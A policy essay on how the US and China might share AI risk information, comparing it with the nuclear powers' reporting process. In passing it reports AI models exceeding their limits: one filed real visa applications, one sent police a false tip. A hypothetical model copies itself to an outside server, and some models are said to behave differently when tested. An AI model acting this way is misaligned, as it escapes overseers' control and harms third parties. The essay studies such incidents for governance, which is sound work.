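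It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it in the Chinese business publication Caixin as due that month. As of a week earlier, neither government had announced a separate date. The published accounts of the Shenzhen summit contain no result attributed to such a round. The officials may have met quietly, as the five nuclear-weapon states did in New York in October. If they did, they have not said publicly whether they settled any of the questions about the channel.

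Abiri argued that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. China already has rules on this.

### What companies file with the Chinese state

Chinese AI companies have to tell their own government far more than the two governments have promised to tell each other. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They must register within ten working days of launch and submit a self-assessment and a description of the algorithm.

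The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, extended this to chatbots and similar services with the same potential influence. Their providers must also carry out a security assessment. If inspectors ask, a provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its data-labelling rules, and how its algorithm works.

China's cybersecurity standards committee explained in February 2024 what the assessment should involve. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It checks a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer.

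Most of this information concerns the content a model produces rather than its capabilities. The list of risks begins with political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, so American officials worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a model's score.

The Interim Measures also have a large exception for organisations that develop a model but offer no service to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore use its strongest system internally, or a military institute can build one, without filing anything under these rules. Other Chinese laws may give the authorities access to such systems, but the public register won't show that they exist.

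The CAC publishes very little of the material in the filings. It releases lists of registered services with their names, providers, locations and filing dates. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services. For algorithms, it also publishes a short description of their purpose and how they work. The regulator keeps the self-assessments, test results and details of training data. An American official can learn from the list that a chatbot exists and that a regulator has accepted it.

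China sets strict deadlines for domestic reporting of cybersecurity incidents. Under rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a relatively serious incident within one hour, and other network operators within four. The rules grade incidents by effects such as leaked personal data, disrupted services and financial loss. They would cover the hacking of an AI company, but probably not a model that deceived its own testers without damaging anything.

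In the United States, California has come closest to a general duty of this kind. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires them to publish their safety frameworks. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperating with China first because the federal government might move more slowly.

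These domestic rules limit what an international channel can do, because a government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. If an American company used the full 15 days and told only California, the federal government might have nothing to tell Beijing for two weeks. Chinese authorities would probably hear sooner about an incident that fitted their categories, and would then have to decide whether to pass it on.

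### What Chinese developers publish

The most useful Chinese disclosures about AI come from companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot AI have published the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, for many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can run, test and modify these models.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025, and described its training methods in a paper that *Nature* published that September after peer review. The company said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of the much larger cost of the underlying model. It added a safety evaluation, rating R1's safeguards as moderate, about the same as those of an older OpenAI model.

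Outsiders didn't have to rely on DeepSeek's account of this, because they could test its models without asking anyone in China for permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and reported in September 2025 that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models it tested for comparison complied with 8 percent. DeepSeek's own comparison used different tests, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

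This is a strong form of verification, but it has limits. The weights don't show what data a company used, what incidents it has had or what it is training now. A company can also choose which models to publish. Alibaba, for example, did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, so publishing more weights isn't always safer.

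Two assessments from December 2025 compare developers in both countries. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about data, computing power, testing and use. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices.

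| Developer | Country | Transparency score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | C+ |
| Google | United States | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | C+ |
| Meta | United States | 31 | D |
| xAI | United States | 14 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | D |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | D− |
| Z.ai | China | Not scored | D |

(The safety grade for Google is for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.)

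Chinese companies don't consistently score lower than American ones on transparency. DeepSeek scored only three points below OpenAI and more than twice as high as xAI. The average transparency score fell from 58 to about 40 in a year, partly because the researchers changed which companies they assessed and what they asked. On safety practices, the three leading American laboratories are clearly ahead, but Meta and xAI got the same grade as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

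Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret but publish long reports on whether those models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Chinese developers have published the weights of more models but fewer tests of that kind. One exception is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 published tests of Chinese and foreign models for biological and chemical risks, hacking, deception and self-replication. It concluded that none of the models had crossed its most serious thresholds.

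The Safety Index may be a little unfair to Chinese companies, because it rewards voluntary disclosure, while these companies answer to a regulator that sees filings the graders don't. The Future of Life Institute made the same point when it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in the summer of 2025. But foreign governments cannot see the filings either.

Voluntary promises have produced less disclosure. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks. By the end of 2025, most of the leading American companies had published one, but Zhipu had not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers and to be more transparent, but readers abroad have few ways to tell whether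 they have done so.

### Reporting schemes that include other countries

The closest thing to a common reporting form for AI comes from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that does not include China. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run it since February 2025 as part of the Hiroshima process. Companies answer the same questions, in seven sections, about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and inform the public, and the OECD publishes their answers.

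The first 20 organisations to report, in April 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese company. The answers are voluntary and mostly in prose, and nobody checks them, so the scheme has some of the same weaknesses as the nuclear reporting form. A Chinese company could answer without revealing much, but it would be submitting to a process that its government had no part in designing.

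China prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first session for July 2026 in Geneva. Two of the panel's experts are Chinese. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's membership.

The panel's task is to summarise published research on non-military AI. It has no mandate to collect declarations from governments and no power to make companies answer its questions. China can therefore support the panel, perhaps sincerely, without disclosing any information.

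Neither China nor the United States joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web, and they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. China had signed the much more general declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. China's absence from the Paris Call fits a pattern of endorsing principles but avoiding schemes that might require it to disclose specific information, though it has not publicly given this as its reason.

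Chinese and American officials justify their positions differently. Under China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, companies should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they offer AI products, and every country has an equal right to develop the technology. On that view, each government supervises the AI on its own territory, and foreigners have no general right to see the results. The Chinese experts' glossary includes a similar condition, that transparency should not harm national interests.

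American officials have asked China for more transparency while rejecting international rules for the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, again opposed global regulation on the day Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The bilateral dialogue is therefore the only official channel in which both governments have agreed to exchange information about AI risks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

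## Whether the nuclear approach would work for AI

The five nuclear-weapon states wrote their glossary and reports under conditions that took decades to form. They were a closed group of recognised equals, a treaty already bound them to pursue disarmament, and participants in a regular conference expected something from them. They could use a settled technical vocabulary, and their governments owned the weapons. The United States and China would have much less to build on in AI, though a few things would be easier.

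### Five conditions

| Condition | In the nuclear case | In AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group of recognised equals | The NPT recognises five states | Two leading countries without any legal status | Partly, and two is easier than five |
| Existing treaty duty | Article VI, with the 2010 Action Plan on reporting | None | No |
| Regular conference that expects a product | Review conferences and their preparatory sessions | Summits and UN meetings that set the two no reporting task | Barely |
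| Settled technical vocabulary | IAEA and arms control treaty terms | Standards for basic terms, but rival definitions of an incident | Partly |
| State ownership | Governments own the warheads | Companies own most advanced models | No, except for military systems |

Having only two parties is an advantage, because two governments can settle a definition faster than five, and in two languages instead of four. At the 2025 Brookings event, Chris Meserole said one reason to start the AI dialogue with only the United States and China was that norms on nuclear non-proliferation had emerged between two powers before they spread.

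The two countries are also closer to parity in AI than in nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that leading companies use their most capable models internally for weeks before release, so the estimate may understate the American lead. Even so, China would find it harder to argue that openness about AI only helps the stronger side.

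No treaty obliges the United States or China to report on AI, which is a serious problem for this approach. Non-nuclear members of the NPT promised not to build nuclear weapons, so they have a claim to know what the five nuclear-weapon states are doing in return. No country has given up advanced AI in exchange for American or Chinese restraint, so none can demand a report on that basis. The two governments will share information with each other only if each expects to gain from it.

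In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an IAPS proposal, Elmgren and Koh see signs that both governments may now be taking AI risks seriously. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi Jinping has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. In the United States, Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight.

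Deadlines mattered a lot in the nuclear case, for both the first common reports in 2014 and the glossary in 2015. American and Chinese leaders meet often, but they can announce an agreement at a summit without having a document to submit. The closest thing to a regular joint report on AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China is among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel. But the panel gives only technical feedback, and governments don't have to declare anything about themselves.

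American and Chinese engineers already share definitions of machine learning and neural networks, but the words for accidents are still changing. In October 2026 three American agencies defined a "control incident" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and thereby breaks limits its operator set. About two weeks later a bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), used "incident" for cyberattacks on AI systems as well as for misuse and malfunctions. Each usage may suit its purpose, but a Chinese official who heard an American say "incident" would need to ask which meaning the speaker intended.

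The lack of state ownership of AI systems matters most. A government that wants to publish its warhead total only has to ask its own officials. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government. The State Department had received the forms but still relied on the company to explain what happened, so the US government can hardly promise Beijing a complete account of American AI incidents.

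Governments do own their military AI, but it is hard to observe. Colin Kahl, in a response included in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". Software that could be used in an attack may be on both civilian and military networks, and an observer cannot easily tell a drone that runs AI from one that doesn't. Kahl adds that the openness needed to settle such questions could expose weaknesses or invite spying. Missile silos are much easier to observe because satellites can count them without access to what is inside.

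A warning about a runaway AI model can help the sender as well as the receiver, if the receiver finds the copies and shuts them down. This advantage has no close parallel in the P5 reports, where a warhead total mostly informs the rival.

### Proposals for a gradual start

American experts suggested a special line for AI emergencies well before the two governments agreed on one. A 2024 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, proposed an "AI hotline" for civilian and military systems, or at least an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. It compared this with the American–Soviet hotline of 1963, which Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their diplomatic messages were.

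The existing communication lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh recall that nobody answered American calls after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. A call on the military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. They therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and use it for routine exchanges, so that the officials at each end know each other before an emergency. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side would use the channel to assign blame.

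On the Chinese side, they suggest the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This choice could bring habits from nuclear diplomacy into AI, because the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs is Sun Xiaobo, its head of arms control, who rejected the American proposal for strategic stability talks at the 2026 review conference. But China has already agreed to talk about AI, and economic officials have led most of the exchanges so far.

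Godek and Elmgren propose the plan closest to the P5 approach in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. In their standing dialogue, the two countries would develop shared definitions, routinely exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The P5 process met the first two conditions fairly well at times. It is less clear that China got any benefit from the talks that would have grown with more disclosure.

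Kahl lists steps the two armed forces could take without a treaty. They could classify the ways AI systems fail, agree on what makes a military action dangerous, and exchange their principles for testing AI systems, though not the code. They could also announce drone swarm exercises in advance and share the safety lessons afterward. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, responding to the same paper, proposes advance notice of deployments, reports after operations, and agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that should be off limits. Both the American and the Chinese expert recommend giving notice of particular events, which China already does for some missile launches.

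Other proposals put scientists first. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results of official talks modest and recommend including more technical experts in unofficial and semi-official dialogues. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain American nuclear weapons, and they would give the national laboratories a key role. Des Browne had a similar plan for the P5 in 2008, before policy officials took over the meetings. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Daily, suggests suitable topics, such as how to test models that behave differently once they detect a test. The two countries could discuss that without accepting binding limits.

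At the same event, Kyle Chan recommended starting with "selective sharing" about a few incidents already in the news. This is realistic, but China is also selective about what it shares in its nuclear reports.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the event that arms control does not suit AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. His argument is sound for limits, since nobody can cap something that neither side can measure. It is weaker against a shared definition, which is one way to start collecting the data.

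Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that the line between civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, while a single AI model can both speed up research and help cause mass deaths. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The incident channel supports this warning, as it still had no announced threshold two months after the September agreement.

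Chinese participants put more weight on politics. Sun Chenghao writes that even the most refined classification of risks will not keep the peace without political trust. Xiao Qian said at the Brookings event that declining trust and technological competition had made confidence-building measures harder to establish. Both are probably right, but the two governments cannot wait for trust to agree on how to report accidents, because those reports are most useful when trust is low.

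Most of these papers call for a first step that leads to others. The nuclear record gives little reason to count on later steps, so the first should be worth taking even if nothing follows it.

### A one-page report

Suppose the United States and China agreed to exchange a one-page, eight-field report on AI every year. No government has proposed this form, and the answers in the table are inferences from what China has written in its nuclear reports.

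| Field | China's likely answer | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Several paragraphs of principle | Long passages on doctrine |
| Responsible body | Names of agencies, with little on how they divide the work | The Central Military Commission, named as the body in command |
| Safety tests before release | Figures on registered services and test procedures, but no results for dangerous capabilities | Exact figures for civil nuclear power |
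| Incidents | A general assurance | No figures on weapons accidents, though China announces some missile launches |
| Training compute above a threshold | Nothing | Silence on the production of fissile material |
| Security of model weights | Policy language | Warnings against disclosing "security-sensitive information" |
| Military use | Policy language, perhaps with the names of systems already on show | Five missiles named after a parade |
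| Human control of nuclear weapons | A clear one-sentence commitment | The no-first-use pledge |

If these guesses are right, China would give figures in one field, names in another and policy language in five, and leave one blank. The page would look nearly full, but an American official would learn only that China supports safe AI, which agencies are involved, and how many chatbots have passed a test of their political content.

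China would be most likely to leave the form's field for training compute empty. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and a form might cover models that took more than 10²⁶, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A Chinese answer would show how well American export controls on chips are working. According to IAPS, Chinese developers already rent large amounts of American computing power from cloud companies outside China, and Washington is under pressure to stop them. A high figure would strengthen the case for tighter controls, while a low one would reveal weakness. The United States kept export controls out of the September talks, so China would get nothing in return for disclosing the figure.

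The American column would have gaps too. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, so American officials might leave the compute field blank simply because they did not have a complete list of those runs. They would presumably say as little as China about military systems.

Broad headings on the form let a government fill the space with prose, so most fields should take a number, a name or a choice between fixed answers. Each should also have a "withheld" box so that omissions are visible.

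| Field | Revised request |
|---|---|
| AI policy | Changes since the last report, in no more than 100 words |
| Responsible body | The office that answers the incident channel, and its deputy |
| Safety tests before release | How many models the country's developers tested for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or evasion of human control, and who ran the tests |
| Incidents | How many events met the agreed definition, and how many notices the government sent |
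| Training compute | How many models exceeded the threshold: none, 1–5, 6–20 or more than 20 |
| Security of model weights | Whether any thefts were confirmed: yes or no |
| Military use | Which exercises the government announced to the other side in advance |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | What a person must do before a launch can go ahead |

The compute bands are a compromise. They resemble the British and French warhead ceilings but also have a lower limit, so readers would see an increase from 4 large models to 15. The military field has a list of notices in place of an essay, which is close to what Kahl and Sun Chenghao recommend.

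The last field is there because a pledge of human control can mean little in practice. Sun writes that in many systems the human role is reduced to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. China and the United States would probably tick "withheld" rather than describe their launch procedures. If so, they should leave the subject to a separate political statement. Countryman suggests extending the American–Chinese principle to all five nuclear-weapon states, and notes that France and Britain have already embraced it.

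China might refuse the revised form, as it refused a standard template for its nuclear reports. It would be more likely to accept it if the two governments exchanged completed forms privately, because a "withheld" box is less embarrassing when only one other government can see it. Other countries would then learn nothing from the reports, which is a considerable drawback because a serious AI accident would harm them too. But American officials would still learn more from a private answer about compute than from a public essay on principles.

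### A definition that officials could use

Both the channel and one line of the revised form depend on an agreed definition of an incident. A definition is operationally useful if it changes what an official does next and if two officials with the same facts would do the same thing. Most entries in the P5 glossary never had to meet that standard because nobody had to act on them. Gomez and Machado make the related point, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that a threshold works only if it is clear what an incident is and who has the data to recognise one.

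Several definitions of an AI incident already exist. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, which have caused actual harm, from "hazards", which could cause it. *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes news of the company's warning as a hazard because the military and geopolitical dangers still lie in the future. It treats the withholding of the Mythos model as a precaution, not an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines incidents much more broadly, as any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Elmgren and Koh want a narrow definition for the US–China channel, limited to discrete events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems such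 as a model's gradual decline.

Three invented cases show how much the choice matters.

- **Port bookings.** A Chinese company tests an agent on a copy of a shipping website. The copy fails, and the agent files 30 false bookings at a real American port. The company notices two months later.
- **Hospital attack.** Criminals trick an American model into ignoring its safeguards and use it to shut down hospital computers in both countries.
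- **Copied model.** During a test, an American company's model copies itself to a rented server in a third country, without any instruction to do so. The company deletes the copy within an hour but can't rule out others.

| Definition | Port bookings | Hospital attack | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Only if the port lost something | Yes | No, a hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Probably | Yes | Probably, as near harm |
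| American "control incident" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elmgren and Koh | No | Yes | Depends on what the model can do |

The American agencies' definition excludes the hospital attack because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. That is sensible for a company checking whether its own controls failed, but for a government whose hospitals are under attack, it would leave out the case that most needs a telephone call. The OECD definition has the opposite weakness, since officials could wait until the copied model hurt somebody before calling it an incident. The database's definition would cover nearly everything, but its editors work from public reports, and a useful warning would usually have to come earlier.

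A definition written for the channel could combine three tests. A government would send a notice when it knows that an AI system has acted outside its operator's instructions, or that someone other than a state has stolen or misused it. The effects must also have reached the other country, or be able to reach it within a week. And the other government must be able to do something useful with the warning. (This wording, too, is an illustration and comes from neither government.)

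The port case passes all three tests if any of the false bookings are still open, because the port can cancel them. If the agent had filed them at a Chinese port, China would not need to tell Washington anything. The hospital attack passes them while the criminals can still attack elsewhere. Once both countries have repaired the weakness, the case belongs in a routine exchange, not an emergency notice.

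The copied model is a harder case because of the words "be able to". The company might think other copies are unlikely, while Chinese officials might want to search their networks immediately. The two governments could settle this with a rule that a model counts as loose until its developer has accounted for every copy. The rule would sometimes cause false alarms, but it could work if both sides applied it the same way, like New START's rule for counting bombers.

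The governments would also have to decide when the reporting deadline starts to run. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The proposal *Incident reporting* would give the two countries 48 hours from the incident, which would have run out about two months before anybody at the company knew. The deadline should instead run from when the developer finds out, and the notice should give the date of the incident so that the other government can see how long detection took. For the copied model, 48 hours would be far too long, so the most urgent cases need a shorter limit.

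Under the same proposal, a notice should describe the model, the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its effects and the planned next steps. IAPS likewise recommends a standard text template. A form like this is more demanding than the annual report, but each item clearly serves a reader who has to decide what to do.

Before adopting a definition, officials in Washington and Beijing could separately use it to sort the same 20 past cases, then compare results. The definition would probably be good enough to start with if they agreed on 18. If they agreed on only 11, the cases they disagreed on would show them which words to fix. The exercise would take a few days, and they could avoid revealing secrets by using only public cases.

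### Objections to starting this way

The P5 took four years to write their first glossary. Over a similar period, the best AI models went from writing passable essays to proving famous theorems. A definition tied to a particular technology or score could therefore be out of date before an AI glossary was finished.

But most of the delay in the nuclear case came from the need for consensus among five governments that met formally once a year. The unofficial American and Chinese experts, who did not need consensus, worked much faster. The American agencies issued their guidance on control incidents within weeks of Anthropic's disclosures and labelled it version 1.0, which suggests they expect to revise it. Two governments could plausibly finish in a few months if they needed only five or six terms and defined them by what a system did rather than how it worked. Countryman advised the P5 that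 drafting joint statements takes time away from explaining positions. That applies here too, so the officials should write only the sentences they need.

The danger that thin reports will replace real disclosure is harder to address. China has cited the common reporting framework as a reason not to adopt a stricter nuclear form, and it could cite an annual AI report in the same way. American officials could do the same if Congress or other countries pressed them for more. A "withheld" box and an expiry date would help a little, because the governments would have to renew the arrangement or explain why they had let it lapse. The incident channel is less open to this abuse. If a serious event occurred and no notice came, at least one government would know that the channel had failed, while the failure of an annual report is harder to pinpoint. This is a good reason to agree on the definition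 first and leave the report for later.

Companies hold most of the facts and have reasons to keep them private. Hoefer notes that a frank incident report may show what engineers knew and when, which is useful for preventing the next accident but also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. After the visa applications came to light, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the process. The agencies' own practices, including the one on notifying the government, are voluntary. Chinese companies face stricter reporting rules, though these were written mainly for content and conventional cybersecurity.

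Neither government can pass on what it doesn't know, so domestic reporting would improve the channel more than further diplomacy. Some legal protection for companies that report early would probably help, provided they still had to pay for any harm they caused. Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue against waiting for it, because the channel will also take time to set up. They are right, so long as neither side treats the absence of a report as proof that nothing has happened.

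Unverified statements might also mislead. A government could deny that weights had been stolen even after discovering the theft, or send a notice blaming criminals for an attack by its own intelligence service. Elmgren and Koh would keep attacks attributed to a state out of the channel, but in the first hours of the hospital attack nobody would know who was responsible. Notices should therefore contain only technical facts that the receiving engineers can compare with their own records, such as which model was involved and which weakness it exploited.

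Other countries can also check China's missile launch notices by watching for the launch. They could check a statement about an AI incident that crossed a border against the traces the incident left in their own country, and a statement about a model with public weights by testing the model. But nobody abroad could check a statement about an unreleased model that never left its developer's computers, so other governments should give such a statement little weight until someone can check it.
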